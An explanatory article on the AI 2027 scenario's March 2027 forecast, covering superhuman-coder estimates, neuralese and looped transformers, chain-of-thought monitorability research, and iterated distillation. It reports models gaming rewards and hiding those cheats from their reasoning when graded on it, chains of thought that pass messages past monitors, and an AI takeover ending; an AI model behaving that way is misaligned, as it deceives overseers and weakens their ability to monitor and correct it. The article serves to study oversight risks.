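# AI 2027's March 2027 forecast: algorithmic breakthroughs and a superhuman coder

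## What the scenario says happens in March 2027

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 to about 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published it on 3 April 2025 as its first major release. The five writers were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had worked in AI safety research; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who handled computing power and security; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over more and more of its research. In one of the two endings, AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone, and in the other, people keep control.

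Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they wrote the scenario because many people talked about an AI takeover but hardly anyone had worked through what one would look like. He added that a concrete story gives critics something specific to reject. The authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, though they knew that many of the details were individually unlikely.

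The year in the title, 2027, was the authors' mode, the year they thought most likely, but their medians (the dates by which they thought the chance reached one half) were later. Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The story kept its date partly for practical reasons. 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and by the time that median had moved later, shifting everything by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting, as Lifland told AXRP.

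AI 2027's forecasts through the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, the scenario has AI speeding up AI research enough to change those trends. AI 2027 describes its guesses for this period, including those for March, as much less grounded.

### How a language model works

The AI systems in the scenario are language models, which read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. To produce a token, a model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, which transform the numbers in turn. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole stack again. The numbers that determine what each layer does are the model's parameters, or weights, and a large model has trillions of them.

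Because the model has a fixed number of layers, it can do only a limited amount of computation per token. For a harder problem, it writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and reads them back, as a person does with scratch paper.

Training sets a model's weights. The model first learns to predict enormous amounts of existing text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Running a finished model doesn't change its weights, but every token uses computing power, or "compute". A company can run many copies of a model at once, but they use chips that could otherwise go to training or to experiments on new methods. This tradeoff matters a lot for the March 2027 forecast.

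### From Agent-1 to Agent-3

AI 2027 measures OpenBrain's acceleration with a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks of work on better algorithms without AI help that would achieve as much as one week with it. The multiplier covers the whole process, including the time experiments take to run. It leaves out progress from buying more chips, which AI 2027 counts as about half of all AI progress. The multiplier is relative to the pace of human researchers working alone, so if they would have halved the cost of training a given model every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, until the remaining ideas ran out.

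OpenBrain builds Agent-1 in late 2025 and uses it for AI research. By early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, and later versions of Agent-1 bring it to 2. Agent-2 follows in January 2027 and never really finishes training. OpenBrain trains it on filtered data generated by other models, pays people billions of dollars to record themselves solving long tasks, and runs reinforcement learning on a growing collection of games, coding problems and research problems. Each day's version trains on data from the previous day's version. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at building and running experiments, but it is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. The multiplier reaches 3, and every researcher in effect manages a team of AIs. In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights,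 so OpenBrain has a close rival at the start of March.

In March, three large datacenters full of Agent-2 copies generate training data day and night, and two more update the weights. With thousands of Agent-2 copies doing research, OpenBrain makes two algorithmic advances. One, which AI 2027 calls neuralese, lets the model carry its reasoning forward as vectors of numbers that people cannot read. The other, iterated distillation and amplification, trains the model to reach answers with little computation that previously took it a lot. Agent-3 combines both advances and is "a fast and cheap superhuman coder". OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times.

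OpenBrain keeps its human engineers because they are needed to manage the copies of Agent-3 and because research taste has proved hard to train, since feedback is slow and data is scarce. Algorithmic progress is now 4 times as fast as it would be without AI. OpenBrain then uses its new coding labor to build training environments for the skills Agent-3 lacks, including exercises in which a thousand copies must do research together.

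### The superhuman coder and its workforce

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines a superhuman coder by the number and speed of the agents a company can run. Using 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. Each agent must, on average, finish the coding tasks of AI research in a thirtieth of the time the company's top coder needs, though it need not "think" 30 times as fast as a person. The system must also do the same for other top coders in their own specialties. The definition does not cover choosing and ranking experiments, but the system would probably have some research taste anyway. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, their next milestone, at 15%.

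Both figures of 30 are stipulations. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses the size of the model to work out whether OpenBrain would have enough compute to run such a workforce. Agent-2's training run uses about a thousand times as much computation as GPT-4's, from which Dean "naively" predicts a model of about 10 trillion parameters. He assigns 6% of OpenBrain's compute to running AI researchers. Running more copies would leave fewer chips for experiments, which the company is already short of by this point. The share of compute used for experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 14% in early 2027 and 35% by the end of that year. Dean describes this whole allocation as a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

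Within the 6%, OpenBrain can choose between many slow copies and few fast ones. Dean's example uses 1,000 imagined in-house chips for 2027, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and able to read 720 terabytes a second. Stored compactly, the model's weights take up 5 terabytes. To write one token, the chip has to read all the weights, plus each copy's working memory of the text so far. Copies on the same chip can share one reading of the weights, so it is efficient to run many copies on each chip.

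At the crowded extreme, every chip holds the model and the working memories of 440 copies, which fill another 11 terabytes. Each step reads 16 terabytes, and a chip can read 720 terabytes a second, so 440,000 copies run at 45 tokens a second each. At the fast extreme, each group of ten chips serves only ten copies. The group reads 7,200 terabytes a second and needs about 5.3 per step, so each copy runs at roughly 1,350 tokens a second, but there are just 1,000 copies in all. Each copy is thirty times faster, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

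Dean expects OpenBrain to settle in between, and here the two supplements' estimates start to differ. For the first quarter of 2027, Dean has 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, which he equates with about 20 times human thinking speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland have 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens a second, on 5% of a larger stock of chips. The two estimates seem to be different points on nearly the same tradeoff curve between number of copies and speed. Total output is 69 million tokens a second in Dean's estimate and 80 million in Kokotajlo and Lifland's. Applying Dean's method to the 4,000 chips he budgets for that quarter, in groups of ten with 200,000 copies spread over them, gives roughly 410 tokens a second.

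*AI 2027* is inconsistent about how many Agent-3 copies make up one superhuman coder. In a note to the PDF edition, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) write that each coder consists of "roughly eight" copies, which may be smaller specialized models to which Agent-3 hands parts of the job. At eight copies per coder, 200,000 copies would make 25,000 coders, but the headline figure of 50,000 implies four copies per coder. As of May 2026, the Alignment Forum copy of *AI 2027* still gave the number as eight. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention the 50,000 figure when describing the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, but do not derive it there either.

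The discrepancy matters little, because either number is far more coding labor than OpenBrain can fully use. By the definition, 50,000 coders would be enough for a company with about 1,670 human researchers, and 25,000 would be enough for one with about 830.

### Why research speeds up only fourfold

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. A superhuman coder takes over the second part. They suppose that writing code becomes about 100 times faster. The definition of a superhuman coder already implies a thirtyfold speedup, and they go higher because the agents are so numerous and all work at the level of the best coder. Research as a whole speeds up much less, because experiments still need time on the chips and people still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next.

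The remaining benefits are indirect, and AI 2027 gives estimated ranges for them. The midpoints in the last column are geometric means, which suit numbers that are multiplied together.

| Factor | What changes | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | The company can pour its chips into one top project at a time | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | Teams put effort into finding versions that need less compute | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
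| Less waste | Agents catch bugs before a run and stop hopeless runs early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Fancier experiments | One run tests more variables | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | Copies of one model share its blind spots | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |

The largest factor is the gain from giving a company's best team all of its chips. Suppose that team now has 20% of them. Having them all would not make it five times faster today, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote its next piece of code. AI 2027's rough guess is 1.5 times. Once code takes almost no time to write, the team can start each experiment as soon as the last one ends, and the speedup could approach the full five times.

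The midpoints multiply to 5.8, which is also the authors' total, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. They round it to 5 and call the result "just a guess". The ranges in the table are also guesses, with no measurements or surveys behind them. The authors had another reason to round down, because the same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They found that too high to believe and adopted 25 instead, based on small surveys. The method deserves limited trust here too, since the authors overruled it by a factor of 17 at the next step.

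The scenario then has algorithmic progress running 4 times faster, where the supplement has 5. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the 4 an "uncertain best guess" and refer back to the supplement's reasoning, but they don't explain the difference. They add that because better algorithms account for only half of overall AI progress, a speedup of 4 in algorithms makes AI as a whole advance roughly twice as fast (simply averaging the two halves gives 2.5 times). Dean also uses 4, as the average for the first quarter of 2027, and has 10 for the second.

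### The objection from Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes the limits of speeding up only part of a process. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the whole process can never become more than ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes.

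Steve Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, used the law to challenge the scenario's multipliers, which rise from 5 for the superhuman coder to 2,000 for superintelligence. Building a model involves many activities, such as collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. Some will be harder to automate than others, and those will hold up the rest. In Newman's experience, this often starts to limit the gains at speed-ups as small as twofold.

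Under Amdahl's law, if coding took up half of researchers' time and became 100 times faster, their work overall would speed up by a factor of just under 2. To reach the March 2027 figure of 4 through saved time alone, coding would have to take up about 76% of their time. Kokotajlo and Lifland do not claim that it does. They argue that abundant coding labor would let the company learn more from each hour of chip time, its scarcest resource. This is a valid way around the law, which assumes that the remaining work stays the same, but it makes the multiplier depend almost entirely on the guesses in the table.

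Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. They imagined an AI that chooses experiments superbly but does nothing to speed up carrying them out. Even if carrying them out takes half of all research time, they argued, much better choices could more than double the rate of progress. Newman answered that research is not a simple product of two factors, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill likely to arrive late. His second point is correct for Agent-3, which AI 2027 itself describes as lacking research taste, so the example supports the scenario's later milestones more than it supports the superhuman coder.

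One of the scenario's authors replied in the comments that the analysis already accounted for bottlenecks, but stressed its uncertainty. Ryan Greenblatt, who is not one of the authors, changed Newman's mind. He pointed out that each milestone refers to the system's weakest relevant ability, so an AI does not count as a superhuman researcher until it beats people at every part of the job, including any part that would otherwise be the bottleneck. In a follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's Law would limit progress after a milestone was reached.

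The concession applies less to the superhuman coder, because that milestone covers only engineering, and people still choose the experiments at human speed. AI 2027's estimate already allows for this, which is why a hundredfold gain in coding becomes only a four- or fivefold gain overall.

Compute is the harder constraint, and AI 2027 has a little evidence about it. AI 2027 surveyed six AI safety researchers on how fast their work would go with a tenth of the compute, and the median answer was 0.6 times the current speed. Frontier research needs more compute than theirs, so AI 2027 lowered this to 0.4 and extrapolated. By that estimate, if every researcher in a company worked 30 times faster, in judgment as well as coding, but had the same chips, progress would be about 7 times faster. A multiplier of 5 from coding alone looks generous by comparison, even though the coders also outnumber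 the staff and are all excellent.

Newman still had two doubts. One was whether anyone had listed everything that goes into building a model. The best available account, by the research group Epoch, covered only the cycle of designing, running and analyzing experiments. The other doubt was about messy tasks, where no program can check whether the work is good. Lifland had argued that long coding projects are messy too. A job that takes a person months produces few intermediate results that a machine could score, so AI may not master it much sooner than other kinds of skilled work. Newman took this to mean that a superhuman coder would have to be close to a general human-level AI, and that OpenBrain would have to build it without a superhuman coder's help. On that reading, the definition answers the objection about speed but makes the milestone harder to reach by March 2027.

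## Reasoning in vectors instead of text

OpenBrain's first advance in March 2027 changes how a language model uses its own earlier work. In an ordinary model, each token has a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which every layer reads and updates. Attention also lets a layer look up the vectors that the layers below it produced for earlier tokens. Information can therefore move forward through the text and up through the layers, but not back down. If the model computes a result in layer 60 while processing one token, layer 5 can't use that result at the next token.

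To get a result back to its bottom layers, the model has to write it down in its chain of thought. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) gives the example of keeping track of something through a long series of changes. The number of steps grows with the length of the series, so a model with a fixed number of layers can't do them all without writing anything down.

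A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits of information, about as much as a single number in the vector. A vector of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 128,000 bits, about 7,700 times as much as a token. The AI Futures Project puts the potential gain more cautiously, at over 1,000 times.

These ratios compare capacity, which can be much larger than the amount of information a model uses. Many of the numbers may be redundant or irrelevant to the next step, and the early layers have to learn to use them. An ordinary model can also compensate by writing thousands of tokens, and its upper layers can still look up the old vectors directly.

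With neuralese, OpenBrain feeds the vector back to the early layers. Agent-3's long-term memory also consists of vectors, whereas earlier agents kept text notes. Some of its memory banks last for a single task, while others serve all the agents that a person or company uses, or all agents doing one kind of job, such as programming. OpenBrain's staff can no longer read the model's reasoning directly, so they have to ask it for a summary or study the vectors with limited tools.

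### Why AI companies had not adopted it

The idea predates the scenario, which cites Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues at Meta published in 2024. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to solve problems by writing out the steps. Then, in stages, they replaced the written steps with vectors from the model's last layer, which they fed directly back in as the next input.

On grade-school math problems, Coconut got 34.1% right, compared with 42.9% for the same model with ordinary written reasoning and 16.5% with none. On an artificial logic test that required searching through a web of relationships, Coconut got 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. So the vectors carried useful reasoning, but the evidence came from a tiny model on narrow tasks. Training also needed written solutions to start from and had to compute the vectors one after another.

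The AI Futures Project thought that this last problem explained why, as far as it knew, no leading company used neuralese in its best models in April 2025. Ordinary training is fast because the whole text is known in advance. When a model trains on "This is an example", it can predict every word at once, since it already has the correct words before each one. With neuralese, the input for each later word includes a vector that the model has to compute from the word before, so it must process the words one at a time. This leaves chips built for parallel calculation idle much of the time. The AI Futures Project guessed that the gain in performance was too small to justify the slower training.

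AI 2027 expected reasoning in vectors to become worthwhile by April 2027, because researchers would find better techniques and companies would devote more of their training to later stages, such as reinforcement learning. There the model already writes its own attempts one token at a time, so switching to vectors would sacrifice less parallel computation.

### Passing vectors from one token to the next

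The better techniques have started to arrive. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a way to avoid most of the waiting. Their model combines the last layer's vector with the token it has just written and feeds the result back in as input. In training, the model first processes a text in parallel, as usual. It then shifts each final vector one place to the right and processes the whole text in parallel again, along with the shifted vectors.

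This trains the model only on short chains of feedback. With *k* passes, a vector can affect inputs at most *k* − 1 tokens later, while a trained model may write thousands of tokens. When Wang and colleagues trained on a mix of one and two passes, the feedback became unstable beyond the length used in training. Adding a third pass for 3% of the training batches fixed this, though they don't fully know why. By a count of passes, the final mix (75% one pass, 22% two, 3% three) takes about 28% more computation than ordinary training on the same text.

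The models had 1 billion parameters and trained on up to 400 billion tokens. They matched or came close to ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and used less than 1% more computation to generate each token.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) then found in their experiments for *Attention Latent Feedback* that sending back the vector from a somewhat earlier layer worked better than sending back the last layer's. The last layer specializes in predicting the next token, which the model is about to receive anyway. Their own design lets every layer read what the layers at its own depth and above produced for the previous token. In a model with 4 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on 17 tests from 45.1% to 47.0%. It also beat the full-bandwidth design at all three model sizes they tried.

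These gains are useful but far smaller than a 7,700-fold increase in capacity might suggest. The models are also thousands of times smaller than the one Dean imagines for Agent-2, and neither design includes long-term vector memory. Still, AI 2027's main explanation for why companies had not adopted vector reasoning, the cost of training, is already weaker than it was in 2025.

It is less clear that such models would stop writing out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues saw shorter chains of thought in some tests. But Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, pointed out that the effect disappeared after Wang's team trained the model to follow instructions.

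### Looping within one token

Another line of research gives a model more computation before it writes each token. A looped transformer passes a token's vector through the same layers several times. After the model writes a token, its early layers start on the next one with only that token and what attention normally provides. Unlike neuralese, looping therefore doesn't increase the information passed from one step to the next.

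Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known example, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, on 800 billion tokens. They varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose the number later. ByteDance's Ouro and the open model Nanbeige4.2 also loop, but far fewer times. The figures below come from Raschka's descriptions, and the last column is their product.

| Model | Parameters | Layers in the loop | Passes | Layers run per token |
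|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 3.5 billion | 4, plus 4 outside it | up to 64 | up to 260 |
| Ouro-Thinking | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2 | 3 billion | 22 | 2 | 44 |

Extra loops help with some tasks more than others. In the Geiping model, scores on a test of everyday common sense leveled off after about eight loops, while math and programming scores kept improving. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two loops because a third added little and made training slower and less stable.

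Looping saves memory, since the model stores fewer layers, but it doesn't save computation. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) points out that looping a model *N* times in training takes about *N* times as much computation, so a looped model should be compared with an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, SMELT, that made this comparison with models of up to 54 billion parameters. It estimated that looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same result. A saving of that size is enough to interest a company that spends billions on training, but it is an ordinary efficiency gain, much smaller than the breakthrough in the scenario.

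### The Astra report

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model, Astra, as a looped transformer, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim (2026) recounts in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report alarmed AI safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if the report was accurate, this might be the worst setback for AI safety so far. Kokotajlo responded only by swearing. In *Red Alert*, Gary Marcus (2026) warned that OpenAI was about to cross a safety red line.

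OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He neither confirmed nor denied the looping. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to the same post.

Raschka thinks Astra very probably uses some looping, but he notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. He credits Astra's performance mainly to better data and training. He also doubts that looping hides much reasoning. Astra needs fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy, but stronger models usually do, because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less.

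So the evidence favors looping within a token, but that evidence is only one anonymous source and a carefully worded reply. Neither the report nor the reply suggests that Astra passes vectors from one token to the next, as Agent-3 does. In a looped model, a chain of reasoning can only get so long before some of it has to pass through a readable word. Neuralese removes that limit, because the hidden chain can get longer with every token.

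The lower the limit, the more reassuring it is. Greenblatt worried that OpenAI might easily be able to raise the number of loops, which it had set low. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked for signs that companies would do so. Its research review, which an AI model wrote and the post's author had mostly not checked, found that loop counts had fallen as looped models got bigger, and that the largest one so far used two. If that pattern holds, companies are unlikely to race to hundreds of loops.

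Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, objected to relying on limited depth at all. Experts in the theory of computation had told him that a limit on depth rules out little unless it is very low, and he called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". Some measurements support him. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measured how long a task, in human working time, models can complete without a chain of thought. That length has doubled roughly every year. According to the LessWrong post, the work also suggested that 1.3 times as many layers are enough to double it, though the researchers were not confident in the figure. If the figure is right, twice the depth would allow tasks about six times as long. Looping will probably help less than adding new layers, according to the post, but "within a factor of two"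 could still be a big change.

People who tested Astra with its written reasoning switched off found that it could connect more facts in a row than GPT-5.6 Sol could. They could not tell whether this came from looping or just from a better model.

### What is at stake for oversight

Before the Astra report, researchers from rival companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had agreed on why the written chain of thought was worth protecting. They wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) with others, including Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, and argued that a person or another AI can read a model's reasoning and spot an intention to misbehave. The method misses some cases, and they warned that it could easily be lost, so they asked developers to consider it when making design decisions.

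Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote the paper. It asked companies to measure and report how well people can monitor their models. A European code of practice now has companies file such reports with the EU's AI Office.

There is good evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps with monitoring it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that see a model's chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that see only its actions. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. The leading models could mostly, though not perfectly, be monitored this way.

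A company could lose this ability without adopting neuralese if the model became able to do hard tasks without writing its reasoning down, or if it learned to control what the written reasoning reveals. The second danger looked small in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were failing, but didn't correct it. In one small model, reinforcement learning on math problems cut the rate at which it followed them more than tenfold.

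By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how training and architecture affect both dangers. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes in architecture further improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over its chain of thought, the reverse of the trend in March. The researchers called both measures imperfect but concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

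In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link with text prediction and asked all leading companies to publish their own figures. If the link holds, part of the problem comes from making models better at predicting text, the first thing they learn to do, and no company could avoid that part simply by refusing to use loops or neuralese.

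Oversight includes reading a model's chain of thought, testing models before release and investigating incidents afterwards. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to examine how well today's oversight would work as models become more capable, and what could weaken it.

### The alternatives the authors allowed for

AI 2027 does not treat neuralese as certain. According to the forecast, models might instead learn to reason in artificial languages that are more efficient than English but hard for people to follow. Companies might also train chains of thought to look nice, which could teach models to pass subtle messages that seem harmless to a monitor. Or the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English. In that case, AI 2027 argues, people would find it much easier to notice an AI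 with the wrong goals, and the story would be more optimistic.

At the end of 2026, the leading models still write their reasoning mostly in English, so the last possibility is the closest to what has happened. But there is evidence that the second is a real danger. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small training run, separate from any released model, Google based the score partly on the chain of thought. The share of cheats (good scores obtained without properly doing the task) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Signs of cheating in its solutions rose by about a quarter, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. In a similar run where the scoring did not use the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before.

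OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally let automated graders see the chain of thought while training some recent models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI investigated whether this had made its models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its final output. It uses no monitor, so it doesn't train the model to fool one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning earlier training had deliberately made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In models without this damage, it also made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning.

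## Training a model on the results of its own expensive thinking

OpenBrain's second advance, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a training loop that starts with a model, M0. In the amplification step, the company uses much more computing power than usual on each task. M0 thinks for longer, uses tools or runs as many parallel copies, and an equally thorough check keeps only the best results. AI 2027 calls this amplified system Amp(M0). In the distillation step, the company trains a new model, M1, to reach the same results faster and with less computing power. It then amplifies M1, trains M2 on the results of Amp(M1), and so on.

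The loop keeps working as long as the amplified system is better than the plain model and the next model gains much of that improvement. In the scenario, amplification produces many research attempts, each labeled as a success or a failure, and OpenBrain distills them with reinforcement learning.

### Where the idea comes from

One source is a proposal about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) asked how to train an AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge, such as designing a transit system. The usual solution is to reward something measurable, such as user ratings, but they warned that an AI trained hard on ratings might learn to manipulate the users.

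In their method, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the learner and combines the answers. The learner then trains to predict the combined answer. At first it answers at random, so the person does all the work and it learns to answer only the simplest questions. The person can then use its answers to work out slightly harder questions, which it learns to answer too. The goal is implicit in how the person splits the questions and combines the answers, with no outside score to define success. The researchers hoped the learner would absorb this goal along with the skill.

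Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a short program in place of the person. The learner did almost as well as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the directly trained learner needed tens of millions of correct answers. They acknowledged that this didn't show that people can split up messy real-world problems.

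The other source is game playing. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) uses DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as its example. Its M0 was a network with random weights that took a Go position as input and estimated how good each move was and who would win. To amplify it, DeepMind added a search program that called the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead. The amplified system played 25,000 games against itself, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favored and each game's winner.

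Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the network could no longer learn much from the version of itself amplified by search. Its Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) was 5,185 with search, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Without search, it was 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Superhuman play still required search, which takes a lot of compute. AI 2027 cites AlphaGo as its precedent, but Agent-3 has to be superhuman while using little enough compute to run as 200,000 copies.

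Ord suggested running the same loop on language models. A company could start with a model like GPT-4o, let it reason at length, and train the next model to give the final answers without the reasoning. Each round might take much less time than training a new model from scratch. He called this a plausible route to rapid self-improvement but said it might level off quickly, need a much larger model each round, take years of engineering, or work only for math and coding.

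The scenario follows Ord's version and diagram. It keeps the loop from Christiano's proposal but drops the person who was supposed to supply the goal. Instead, a checker determines what counts as good work. This is not a problem in Go, because the rules determine who won.

### Why the checker matters

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task 20% of the time. In 16 independent tries, it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁶) of succeeding at least once. If the company can tell which tries succeeded, it can keep those and have good training data for nearly every task.

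Suppose the checker passes every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. If 20 of the model's 100 answers are correct, the checker passes those 20 and 4 of the 80 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted answers are right. On harder tasks, where the model succeeds only 2% of the time, the checker passes 2 correct answers and about 5 wrong ones, so only 29% are right. To get back to 83%, it would have to pass only about 0.4% of wrong answers. The checker therefore needs to be most accurate on the hardest tasks, where the model has the most to learn.

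Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, ran a loop of this kind. They asked a model with 14 billion parameters to write complete video games, with eight attempts at each brief, and kept only the games that started without errors. They retrained the model on these successes and repeated the process. On types of game it had never trained on, the share that started without errors rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2% over three rounds. When they instead used a lenient check that passed 887 of 888 attempts, the gain from the first round disappeared.

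In a second experiment, on programming problems, they varied the share of correct answers in the training data while keeping the amount of data fixed. The gain fell almost linearly, from 7.4 percentage points with only correct answers to 3.6 with half and 1.9 with a quarter. At that rate, a 29% share, as in the example, would preserve less than a third of the gain. Wrongly rejecting correct answers barely reduced the gain as long as enough remained, so a strict checker is better than a lenient one.

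Even a strict checker can miss failures it doesn't test for. A separate AI judge, not used in training, counted the games that both started and did what the brief asked. These rose from 5% to about 14% of all games, but by the end most of the games that started did not do what the brief asked.

### More abilities, or the same ones more reliably?

The most common form of self-training is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. This method became famous with DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025. The model being trained typically makes 8 or 16 attempts at each problem. The AI Futures Project counts such training as an early version of IDA. The amplification is modest because it consists of a few extra attempts and a check.

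Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned how far this can go in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was correct, so a model's score was the same as if a perfect checker had picked its best attempt. Trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more with tens or hundreds. On one math test with 128 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved by an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's.

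That is a serious problem for IDA, because it means Amp(M1) was worse than Amp(M0), so another round would have had less to learn from. Two smaller studies also suggest that training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school math problems that a small model got right only after training. The original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with 1 billion parameters through training. Its accuracy on the first try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while its internal signals of arithmetic mistakes hardly changed. But the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%. That is a gain of only about three problems out of 128, but it means the range of problems the model could solve didn't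 shrink.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the shrinking comes from training on the wrong problems. A model that succeeds once in 8 attempts will almost certainly succeed within 256, so further practice on that problem can't extend the range of problems it can solve and only makes its attempts more alike. In their run, the last three quarters of training raised first-try accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut the score with 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the original model had never solved, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained only on problems with no success in 8 attempts, the model's range grew on the harder tests.

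With ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from such problems, because each attempt is compared with the average of its group, and when all attempts fail they score the same. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems at the edge of what the model could solve. Three rounds of this raised the models' average score with 256 attempts by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method helps less if a company already has the strongest model, because the solutions must then come from people or from the amplified model itself.

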